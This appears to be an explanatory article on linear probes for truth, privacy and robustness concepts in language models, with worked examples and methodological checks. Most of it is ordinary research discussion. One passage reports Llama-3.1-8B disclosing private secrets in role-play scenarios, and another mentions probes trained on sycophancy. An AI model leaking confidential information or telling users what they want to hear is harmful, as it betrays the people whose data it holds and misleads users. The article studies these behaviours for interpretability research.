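A logistic regression on these features classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715, without using the questions or any activations. Negation mattered most, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negations. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A rule that called an answer true only if it opened with a negation would classify about 60% of the answers correctly. This cue arises naturally when questions ask about misconceptions, because the correct answer is often "No".

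Qian and colleagues' study predates the two-answer version, so they used the older candidate answers, which nobody had matched in this way. Those answers may contain cues that are at least as strong, so an accuracy just under 70% on this dataset would give little reason to think that the probe was detecting truth.

Namjoo and colleagues also tested classifiers on 131 questions where the false answer, rather than the true one, has the negation, hedging or extra length. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA got only 26.7% right, so it had evidently learned to rely on the wording. After the researchers removed the TruthfulQA pairs that contributed most to these cues and trained it on the remaining 476, its accuracy rose to 45.0%. A classifier based on ModernBERT got 61.8% right before the removal and 73.3% after it. The dependence on wording therefore varies a lot between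 models, and researchers would have to run the same test on Amber's probes to know how much it affects them.

### Early truth probes

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained some of the first truth classifiers on language models' activations in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). Their classifiers were small neural networks instead of linear probes. Marks and Tegmark then showed that linear probes could also separate true from false statements. They used short, unambiguous sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and tested whether a probe trained on one dataset worked on another.

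*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with classifiers that see only words and short word sequences. On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, these classifiers do little better than chance, unlike on TruthfulQA. The paper also compares how well the two kinds of classifier transfer between datasets when trained on the same statements. The table shows two of the results, with accuracies for the difference-of-means probes on two sizes of Llama 2.

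| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations, with and without "not" | Spanish–English translations with "not" | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| "X is larger than Y" | "X is smaller than Y" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The result for translations is some of the best evidence that a probe can find something close to truth, because the probe had never seen a statement about translation and the wording did not indicate which statements were true. The result also rules out an explanation raised in the discussion of *How Well Do Truth Probes Generalise*, that a probe might detect only whether two terms are closely associated, like "Beijing" and "China". Such a probe would get negated statements backwards. It would label "The Spanish word *perro* does not mean 'dog'" as true because the two words are associated, and it would label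 the true version, which names some other animal, as false.

The number comparisons show that the same method can fail badly. A classifier trained on statements like "Eighty is larger than sixty" can learn that true statements tend to start with a large number. That rule gives the wrong answer for "smaller than", and the probe for the 13B model made nearly the same mistake. The 70B model's probe avoided the reversal but was right only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The difference between the two models fits Marks and Tegmark's argument that larger models represent truth more abstractly.

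### The negation objection and the reply

A classifier that detects truth should work on both a statement and its negation, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", which share almost all their words but have opposite truth values. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on.

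In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler replied that the activations do encode truth, but along two directions. One direction, t_G, separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The other, t_P, does so for affirmative statements but points the opposite way for negated ones. A simplified version of this idea writes the activation as

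h = μ + τg t_G + τpq t_P,

where μ is the overall average, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The numbers g and q set the strength of the two directions.

In this invented example, g = 1, q = 2, μ = 0, and the two directions are the horizontal and vertical axes. Training a difference-of-means probe on only the affirmative statements gives d = (2, 4). Training another on all four statements gives d = (2, 0).

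| Statement | True? | Activation | Score, affirmative training | Score, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France." | Yes | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| "Paris is in Australia." | No | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| "Paris is not in Australia." | Yes | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| "Paris is not in France." | No | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The affirmative-only probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated statements incorrectly. Adding negated statements to the training set cancels t_P and leaves t_G, so the resulting probe classifies all four correctly. More generally, the affirmative-only probe gives a true negated statement a score of 2(g² − q²), so it classifies negated statements correctly when t_G is stronger than t_P and swaps true and false when t_P is stronger.

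Poulis and colleagues found both outcomes in a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities showed the same pattern when tested on negated statements. In layers 4 to 10, their AUC was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, they transferred well.

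The objection and the reply could therefore both be right, but at different layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure occurs at a stage in the model's processing and is not a general property of how models encode truth. The same probes were almost perfect on held-out affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards, so their held-out accuracy did not indicate that they would reverse on negated statements.

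*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion, and proposes that transfer to negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. It trains probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tests them on the negated versions. But it counts any AUC above 0.5 as successful transfer, even if the probe barely beats chance.

True answers in TruthfulQA also contain more negations than false ones, so the presence of "not" predicts the label by itself. A probe could rely on that cue without using either of Bürger and colleagues' truth directions.

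### How far do truth directions transfer?

Poulis and colleagues also tested harder statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained a readable signal for the longer lists, but the first probe's direction did not capture it.

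Transfer from arithmetic to geography worked much better. A probe trained on single sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", averaged an AUC of 0.96 on three kinds of statement about cities: plain, negated, and two facts joined by "and". Its AUC on negated statements must have been at least about 0.87, even if it was perfect on the other two kinds. Sums and city names share almost no vocabulary, so this probe must have found something fairly general. The simplest alternative to truth is that the probe detects the surprising word or number at the end of a false statement. Negation makes that less likely, because "Paris is not in Australia" is true but ends in a word that has little to do with Paris.

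Even the prompt can change the probe's direction. When Poulis and colleagues added the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the probe directions for simple facts about cities became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. A probe trained on bare statements can therefore lose accuracy when someone asks the model to judge them. They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may be less sensitive.

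*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one dataset often fail on others, and that their weights are nearly perpendicular. It concludes that models have no universal direction for truth. But probes in this kind of study predict whether the model's own answer is correct, whereas Marks and Tegmark gave the model statements that someone else had written. Perpendicular weights are also weak evidence for separate representations, because logistic regression also adjusts its weights to unrelated variation, which differs between datasets. Two probes could therefore have very different weights even if truth shifts the activations in the same way in both datasets.

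*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth, worked well on the other four. Probes trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer to these types. Neither did probes trained on "expectation-inverted" lies, whose AUC was only about 0.28. But a probe trained on all the domains together did well on every dataset, so a shared direction existed even though training on one domain didn't always find it. Similarly, affirmative statements alone didn't isolate t_G in the Paris example.

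Junteng Liu and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that probes generalised better after training on more than 40 datasets. In the Llama test, however, the combined probe had trained on examples from many of the domains it was tested on, which makes doing well on them easier than on a new domain.

Later training can also make these directions less similar. Probes transferred much better between sycophancy and the five types of truth in base models, which have had only pre-training, than in the chat versions. Results from pre-training checkpoints such as Amber's may therefore not hold for the finished chat model.

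### How could a truth direction form during training?

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, including false text, so it isn't obvious why the model would represent truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page claims that the moon landing was a hoax, the model can predict the rest better by expecting more false claims.

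One study of 2,913 news articles found a small tendency for false events to cluster in the same article. Annotators had marked about 2.1% of the events mentioned as certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be marked false with a probability of 0.00044. The actual probability was 0.0009, about twice as high.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer transformer on sequences such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ, both capitals are correct, and otherwise both are random. The model can therefore predict the second capital better by using whether the first is correct. With many possible capitals, this lowers its loss on the second capital by up to h(ρ) bits, where h is the binary entropy function. The maximum reduction is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 and 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

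In the simplest version of the model, the truth signal comes from comparing the model's prediction with the text. The model adds a vector for the capital it has memorised and subtracts one for the capital in the text. The two vectors largely cancel if the capitals match, and otherwise leave a remainder whose direction depends on the particular error. A flat boundary can separate these activations only after normalisation, a standard step that rescales each activation to a fixed length.

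A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose a correct capital gives the activation (1, 0), and two different errors give (1, 1.73) and (1, −1.73). The correct case lies halfway between the errors, so no straight line can put it on one side and both errors on the other. Dividing each activation by its length gives (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). A vertical line at 0.75 now separates the correct case from both errors.

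With trainable word vectors and ρ = 0.99, the model memorised the capitals within about 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500. The same order appeared in small transformers trained on English sentences about facts. Llama 3 8B also showed signs of the proposed incentive. It was about 4.6 times less likely to complete a factual statement correctly after two false sentences than after two true ones.

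The results are less clear in Pythia-6.9B. At each checkpoint, Ravfogel and colleagues measured how often the model completed a fact correctly and how accurately a probe classified the preceding statements as true or false.

| Training step | Tokens seen | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2 billion | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 55% | 0.67 |
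| 60,000 | 126 billion | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 88% | 0.83 |

Unlike in the toy model, the two measures rise together for most of training, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the signal in Pythia. They present their mechanism as one way the signal could arise and don't claim that it explains all models. The table includes an untrained baseline, which the Amber results lack. The baseline's AUC of 0.38 is below chance, which may be due to noise or to splitting matched prompts between the training and test sets.

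The toy model also treats the most frequent answer as the true one, so it can't show how a model would learn to tell truth from popularity. If real truth directions form only as they do in the toy model, they should mark popular misconceptions as true, and a probe trained on facts about cities should do worse than chance on TruthfulQA. If the probe ranked the correct answers higher, even on the 476 pairs with weaker wording cues, its direction would have to track more than how often people repeat a claim.

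## What does a probe pick up in the privacy and robustness pairs?

In the robustness pair, a probe can score almost perfectly by detecting stray capital letters, so a high score is weak evidence that the model handles them well. The privacy pair is harder to interpret because GPT-4 wrote and checked many of the examples. Its labels should reflect social norms, but a probe may instead learn GPT-4's judgment or writing style.

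### Contextual integrity and ConfAIde

The privacy texts in Qian and colleagues' study build on contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that information has no fixed level of privacy. What matters is whether the information flows as the norms of its setting allow. Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, list the five parameters that describe a flow:

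- the data subject, such as a patient;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes on, such as in confidence or for money.

A clinic may send a patient's history to a specialist who will treat her, but it violates her privacy if it sends the same history to an insurance company for marketing.

Mireshghallah and colleagues based their benchmark, ConfAIde, on this theory. It has four tiers of increasing difficulty, and Qian and colleagues used the second. Each vignette in this tier states that someone collects a type of information for some purpose, for example that your doctor collects information about your health to treat you. The 98 vignettes combine seven types of information with seven collectors, each of whom has two purposes. In a second version of the tier, GPT-4 expanded the vignettes into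 short stories. Five crowdworkers rated how well each flow met their privacy expectations, from −100 to 100. The averages were −62 for the vignettes and −40 for the stories, so people disapproved of the typical flow.

A probe could predict many of these ratings without weighing the context. It could give each phrase a score, such as a low one for "social security number" and a high one for "your doctor", and add them up. Adding scores fails when the verdict depends on the combination:

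| Collector | Health information | Salary information |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Acceptable | Violation |
| Employer | Violation | Acceptable |

The two collectors have scores d and e, and the two types of information have scores h and s. The acceptable flows require d + h > 0 and e + s > 0, so the sum of all four scores must be positive. The violations require d + s < 0 and e + h < 0, so the same sum must be negative. No set of scores can meet both conditions. A linear probe could therefore classify all four flows correctly only if the model had already combined the collector with the information. This would make accuracy on crossed sets like this one much better evidence of contextual integrity than accuracy on the whole dataset.

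### What GPT-4 added to the privacy data

ConfAIde's second tier is small, so Qian and colleagues had GPT-4 write more examples. They used legal scholar Daniel Solove's taxonomy of privacy harms, which has 16 subcategories in four groups, and prompted GPT-4 with two to six examples for each subcategory. They then had GPT-4 assess each new text for privacy violations five times and kept the texts on which its judgments agreed.

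This filter removes texts that GPT-4 judges inconsistently. If GPT-4 calls a text a violation with probability p in each of five independent judgments, the text survives with probability p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵. That is 6% when p is 0.5, 33% when p is 0.8 and 95% when p is 0.99. But the filter doesn't remove consistent mistakes. If GPT-4 calls a harmless practice a violation 99% of the time, the text still has a 95% chance of entering the dataset, even though the judgment is wrong.

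GPT-4's judgments differ from people's. Mireshghallah and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.47 between its ratings and crowdworkers' on the vignettes, and 0.76 on the stories. GPT-4 was stricter, with averages of −82 and −58, both about 20 points below people's. It probably agrees with people more often on the clear-cut texts that pass five assessments. Still, a probe trained on these texts could learn GPT-4's standard rather than people's, and its held-out accuracy wouldn't reveal this because GPT-4 also selected the test texts.

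The probe could also gain accuracy by telling the dataset's two sources apart by ConfAIde's template. Suppose that 80 of the 98 vignettes count as violations, and that the researchers add 302 generated texts to reach 200 in each class. Labelling every vignette a violation and every generated text acceptable would then classify 80 + 182 = 262 of the 400 texts correctly, or about 66%. GPT-4's wording could add cues if, for instance, it often writes "without her consent" in violations. Qian and colleagues don't report accuracy by source or the accuracy of a classifier given only the words.

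AmberChat got 50.55% right on a two-choice version of ConfAIde's questions. Its score was exactly the same after two different attempts to steer it towards fairer answers, which suggests that it may have given nearly the same answer every time. AmberChat showed no sign that it could tell the two classes of text apart when asked, though Amber's activations may separate them.

### Three things that a "privacy probe" could detect

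Researchers use the word "privacy" for at least three different labels. The examples in the table are invented.

| Target | One side | Other side | What determines the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | "The bank sent Omar's statement to his landlord." | "The bank sent Omar's statement to his accountant." | Social norms |
| Personal data in the text | "Call Omar Haddad on 555-0142." | "Call the office before noon." | The content of the text |
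| Text in the training data | A web page that the developers used | A similar page that they didn't use | The history of the model |

Personal data, privacy violations and membership in the training data are different targets, so a probe for one can't be used as a probe for another. Both sentences about the bank contain personal data, but only one describes a violation. A recipe in the training data contains no personal data and describes no violation. Membership depends on the model as well as the text, because the same page can be in one model's training data and missing from another's. Qian and colleagues' probes target only violations.

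#### Recognising a violation

Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 500 matched pairs of template sentences. The sentences in each pair describe the same person and information but differ in the recipient and the transmission principle. In one pair, a doctor discusses a patient's depression with a consulting specialist in one sentence and with friends at a dinner party in the other.

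Linear probes reached a perfect AUC at the best layer of all four models. This score is less impressive than it looks because the words "dinner party" would be enough to classify that pair, and Wang and colleagues report no baseline that uses only the words. They also ended each text with the start of a verdict, "From a privacy standpoint, this practice is", and took the activation at the last token. The model's next words would judge whether the practice is acceptable, so the probe may be detecting the upcoming answer. Qian and colleagues didn't describe adding anything like this to their probing texts.

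Transfer to another dataset is a better test. Probes trained only on the templates reached an AUC of up to 0.84 on ConfAIde's second tier, whose sentences have a different form. The probes must therefore pick up something the two datasets share. This could be a norm about information flows or a simpler contrast, such as professional care versus gossip and marketing.

Wang and colleagues conclude, partly from principal component analysis, that models don't encode privacy along a single direction. For each pair, they subtracted one sentence's activation from the other's. They then centred these differences on their mean and found the direction along which the differences varied most. On ConfAIde, this direction alone had an AUC of 0.43, compared with 0.77 for the top three directions together.

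Centring the pair differences removes the average difference between the two classes, which is what a concept direction should capture. Suppose three pairs differ by (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1). After centring, these become (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1), so the analysis returns the vertical direction and misses the horizontal one, which separates the classes. The probe that reached 0.84 was a logistic regression with one weight vector, so a single direction did carry much of the signal.

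They also varied the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle one at a time, with five options each. Activations almost perfectly predicted which option a text contained, and the directions that identified one parameter did no better than chance on the other two. This shows that the model represents recipients separately from types of information. Whether it also represents which combinations are acceptable remains untested, because the labels were the options themselves, much like the group markers in Hai and Li's experiments.

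Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B play characters who knew someone's secret. It disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 scenarios, half of which allowed sharing. If that figure counts only improper disclosures, the model revealed the secret in 85 of the 100 scenarios where it should have kept it. Wang and colleagues call the contrast with the probe's perfect score a "privacy awareness gap". But the two results come from different texts and tasks, and the model may have failed to apply the norm in conversation because nothing in the prompt asked it to judge privacy.

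#### Detecting personal data

There is little evidence on whether a linear probe can detect personal data. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) ran a small experiment on Qwen3.5-9B. They took about 1,100 long documents, inserted a passage with synthetic personal data into half of them, and cut them to 2,048 tokens. They trained three detectors on 1,000 documents and tested them on 100.

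A small neural network that read the average of all last-layer activations reached 72%. Two detectors that could attend to individual positions reached 100%. One scored every token separately and kept the highest scores, and the other reused a part of the model that drafts upcoming tokens. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging, because 40 tokens of personal data among 2,048 would supply only 2% of the average. The token-scoring detector also read a middle layer instead of the last one, so the choice of layer may explain part of the gap.

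None of the three is a linear probe on a single activation. The perfect scores may also come from detecting an abrupt change of subject, because the inserted passages came from a different dataset than the surrounding documents, and the other half of the documents had nothing inserted. Adding passages that are equally out of place but contain no personal data to that other half would remove this cue.

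#### Detecting training data

Developers and auditors want to know whether a model was trained on a given text, for example to check whether the training data included private documents. *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection* (2024) proposed detecting this with a logistic regression probe trained on activations, instead of relying on the probability the model assigns to the text.

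In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested such probes at every layer of two models. They compared each probe with a classifier that used only word frequencies and simple text statistics, and retrained the probes with shuffled labels as a control.

| Model | Texts | Stage of training | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | WikiMIA-2024-Hard | Pre-training | 0.78 |
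| Tulu3 | WildChat | Post-training | 0.605 |
| Tulu3 | Aya | Post-training | 0.553 |

The probe scores highest on WikiMIA-2024-Hard, which is also the hardest dataset to interpret. It separates the two classes by date, so the texts that Qwen2 hadn't seen are also the more recent ones. Dai and colleagues report that the probe did much better than the text-only classifier, which makes simple wording an unlikely explanation. But a language model's activations contain far more information about the world than word frequencies do. They could indicate that an event is unfamiliar or that a text is recent, even if they didn't distinguish older texts the model had seen from older texts it hadn't.

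For Tulu3, the researchers compared examples its developers used in training with held-out examples from the same two collections, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. Under the sample-size rule for bias audits, reliably detecting an AUC of 0.553 takes about 730 held-out texts. The Tulu3 results come from a different model and a later stage of training, so the date split may not account for the whole difference.

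The training method also affects whether a text's membership in the training data can be detected. In a separate experiment with 64 maths problems in the training data and 64 held out, Dai and colleagues ranked the problems by how well Qwen2-7B predicted their reference solutions. The AUC for separating the two sets was 0.49 before the model trained on the problems. It rose to 0.66 after one pass of ordinary fine-tuning and 0.91 after two. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the final answer left the AUC at 0.49, although the model became better at solving the problems it had trained on. This method uses the model's predictions instead of a probe, but the result shows that developers may have trained on a text even if a test fails to detect it.

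### Perturbed SST-2 and the capital-letter shortcut

The robustness pair contrasts sentences from SST-2, a sentiment classification dataset, with copies in which the case of random letters is changed. The main text of Qian and colleagues' paper gives the rate as 5% of letters, but the appendix gives 20%.

Changing a letter can alter how the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits a word. Depending on the tokenizer, "funny" may be a single token, while "fUnny" may become "f", "Un" and "ny". *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with an inserted letter, where "young" is one token but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". Altered sentences therefore tend to contain more tokens, and more unusual ones, than the originals. A probe could pick up the capitals, the fragments or both.

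Qian and colleagues don't say whether their original sentences contained capitals. If all of them were in lower case, the rule "a sentence with a capital is perturbed" would be about 98% accurate for sentences with 60 letters. At the 5% rate, a copy of such a sentence stays unchanged with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, if each letter changes independently. The rule would correctly classify the other 95.4% of the copies and all of the originals, so its accuracy would be (100% + 95.4%)/2.

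| Letters in the sentence | Accuracy at the 5% rate | Accuracy at the 20% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 99% |
| 60 | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 99.7% | Almost 100% |

Under these assumptions, no classifier can beat the rule, because the only copies it misses are identical to their originals. The rate also matters for short sentences, so the discrepancy between the main text and the appendix makes a given probe score harder to judge.

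Ordinary capitals at the start of sentences would make this rule unreliable, but the rule "a capital inside a word means perturbed" avoids the problem. If 48 of the 60 letters are not at the start of a word, the new rule would catch 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or 91%, of the copies. Its accuracy would be about 96%, provided that the originals have no capitals inside words.

The capital is usually earlier in the sentence, so a last-token probe can apply these rules only if attention has moved some information about it to the last token. High accuracy therefore shows that Amber does this.

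### Detecting a change and being unaffected by it

A robust model gives the same answer to both versions of a sentence. If it classifies "a warm and funny film" as positive, it should also classify "a waRm and fUnny filM" as positive. The probe measures whether the model's activations differ between the versions, which is separate from whether its answers differ and can even seem like the opposite of robustness.

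An invented two-dimensional example shows how the two are related. The model calls a review positive if the first coordinate of its activation is above zero. A clean positive review has the activation (2, 0) and a clean negative one has (−2, 0). The table gives four possible effects of changing the letters.

| Altered positive review | Altered negative review | Best accuracy of a perturbation probe | Sentiment accuracy on altered reviews |
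|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (−2, 3) | 100% | 100% |
| (−1, 3) | (−1, 3) | 100% | 50% |
| (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 50% | 100% |
| (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | 50% | 0% |

In the top row, the model is robust and the change is easy to detect, because the change moves the activations vertically while the sentiment answer depends only on the horizontal position. In the second row, the probe does equally well, but the model calls every altered review negative. The probe's score alone can't distinguish these two models.

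Keeping a trace of the altered letters can be useful. A model needs information about capitalization to proofread or copy a text, even though capitalization should not affect its sentiment judgments. It could also use the trace to recover the intended word. In that case, detecting a change would help make the model robust, and removing the trace too early could reduce that robustness.

To measure robustness, researchers have to compare the model's answers on clean and altered versions of the same sentences, because accuracy alone can hide changes. If ten answers in a hundred go from right to wrong and another ten go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of the answers have changed.

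Qian and colleagues report that AmberChat scored 57.6% on perturbed SST-2 with a prompt from an earlier study of ChatGPT's robustness. They give no score for the clean sentences, so the low figure could mean either that the capitals confused AmberChat or that it was already poor at the task.

### Do models that detect typos also cope with them?

We lack direct comparisons between a linear perturbation probe and a model's accuracy on the same altered texts. Tsuji and colleagues come closest, though they studied individual neurons (single units in a feed-forward network) and inserted characters instead of changing letter case.

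They asked models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". For each model, they selected definitions it answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important token. They looked for neurons that were more active on the altered definitions than on the clean ones.

Tsuji and colleagues also controlled for how typos break up words. For each altered definition, they made a correctly spelled version with the same number of tokens, for example by splitting "young" into "y" and "oung". They then scored each neuron by its average activation on the typos minus the higher of its averages on the clean text and the split words. A neuron that averages 2.0 on typos, 0.5 on clean text and 1.5 on split words scores only 0.5, because most of its response comes from the splitting. The same control would help with perturbed SST-2. If a probe also flagged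 correctly spelled sentences with oddly split words, it would be detecting fragments instead of capitals.

The researchers called the top 0.5% of neurons "typo neurons" and switched them off in three sizes of Gemma 2. The gap in the table is the drop in accuracy caused by a single typo, in percentage points.

| Model | Typo neurons | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with one typo | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
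| Gemma 2 2B | On | 100% | 86% | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Off | 84% | 73% | 11 |
| Gemma 2 9B | On | 100% | 93% | 7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Off | 93% | 90% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | On | 100% | 95% | 5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Off | 96% | 91% | 5 |

Switching off the same number of random neurons reduced clean accuracy by at most 2 points, so the typo neurons matter. Tsuji and colleagues take the lower accuracy on text with typos as a sign that these neurons help fix typos. But if they mainly fixed typos, switching them off should widen the gap between clean and typo accuracy, and it didn't widen in any of the three models. The neurons seem to be just as important for reading correctly spelled words, a role the researchers also consider likely.

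The layer where a model responds to a typo may matter more than how strongly it responds overall. Tsuji and colleagues compared 100 definitions that a model answered correctly despite a typo with 100 that it got wrong. In all three models, the correct answers came with more typo neurons in the layers about 20% to 40% of the way through the network. In the two larger models, the wrong answers came with more typo neurons in the earliest layers.

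## How can one tell whether a probe has found the concept or a shortcut?

No single test can show whether a probe has found the concept or a shortcut, because a high score can have many causes. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset without being the concept, such as the negations in TruthfulQA's true answers. Researchers can rule out particular shortcuts and statistical errors, but each needs its own check. Most of these checks are easy to run, but few studies of the five concept pairs report them.

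### Why training accuracy proves nothing

In 4,096 dimensions, a probe can fit any labelling of 4,097 texts, and Cover's theorem, which Thomas Cover published in 1965, gives the odds for larger sets. For N points in general position in D dimensions, a hyperplane can separate

2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, D)]

of the 2ᴺ possible labellings, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Six points in a plane have 64 labellings, for example, and a straight line can separate 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32 of them. In 4,096 dimensions, the share drops suddenly at around 8,194 points:

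| Training texts | Share of labellings that a hyperplane can separate |
|---|---|
| Up to 4,097 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1% |

So if someone labelled 8,000 texts by tossing a coin, a probe could almost certainly still get every training text right.

Real activations are harder to separate than this suggests. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that the 8,192-entry activations in its data effectively varied along fewer than 100 directions. Fitting random labels would then take very large weights on directions with almost no variation, which the regularisation penalty discourages. Training accuracy still overstates the probe's performance by an unknown amount. Held-out accuracy avoids this problem, because a probe that has memorised random labels gets only about half of new texts right.

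### The best of many probes

Held-out accuracy can still be too high if researchers train many probes and report the best one. Suppose 32 probes, one per layer, all perform at chance. On 200 test texts, each score has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 32 independent scores is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best probe scores about 57%. If the true accuracy is instead 85% at every layer, the best probe scores about 90%.

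The real gain is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their probes tend to make the same mistakes. Selection is unlikely to explain why Amber's probes do best in the middle layers, since Qian and colleagues found the same pattern in all five datasets. But quoting only the best layer's accuracy would overstate how accurate the probes are.

Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer without looking at the test data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) did so for probes that detect harmful requests. The study divided its prompts into eight groups and held one out. For every layer, it fitted a difference-of-means direction on six of the other groups and scored it on the seventh, repeating this until each of the seven had been used for scoring. The layer with the best average score was the only one tested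 on the held-out group. In Qwen2.5-14B, the chosen layer ranged from 27 to 45 depending on which group was held out, so the best layer was quite uncertain.

The layer with the highest score may be the wrong one even when its score isn't due to chance. Poulis and colleagues trained truth probes on early layers that were almost perfect on held-out affirmative statements but labeled true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Someone who chose a layer by its score on affirmative statements could have picked one of these probes.

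### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task measures how much a probe can learn by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used it to test probes for part-of-speech tagging, which predict whether a word is a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave every word a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

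They compared probes on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo's representations. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers, because the linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4).

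Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, repeated the comparison on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. Their probes predicted either a word's inflection, such as past tense, or its base form, such as "walk" for "walked". On both tasks, linear probes were on average more selective than small neural networks. For inflection, accuracy was usually above 90% and selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6. For base forms, linear probes were 80–100% accurate in the early layers of the English models, but selectivity was close to zero.

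Li and Subramani take the low selectivity as a sign that the probes relied on surface correlations, but one would expect near-zero selectivity on the base-form task even if the model represented base forms well. The task closely resembles its own control. "Walked" nearly always has the base form "walk", so a probe can solve both tasks by learning a label for each word.

Two earlier papers also question how to read selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, while the control task gives it one tag everywhere, so the two tasks differ in more than whether the labels are meaningful. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier seemed the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other experiments had indicated the opposite.

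For the five pairs, the control task needs a different design because the labels apply to whole texts. If every text gets its own random label, any probe will score about 50% on new texts, so subtracting this control accuracy from the probe's accuracy on the real labels gives no new information. Each random label has to be assigned to all texts that share some feature.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests for a shortcut in probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Success was more common for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat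 those trained on the shuffled labels by an average AUC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must detect something besides position.

The same approach would work for toxicity. Suppose raters found 80% of the statements about one group toxic but only 20% of those about another. Shuffling the labels within each group keeps these percentages but breaks the link between a statement and its label. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels could still reach 80% accuracy by recognising the group, so a real probe with 85% accuracy would be only 5 points better than one that used the group alone.

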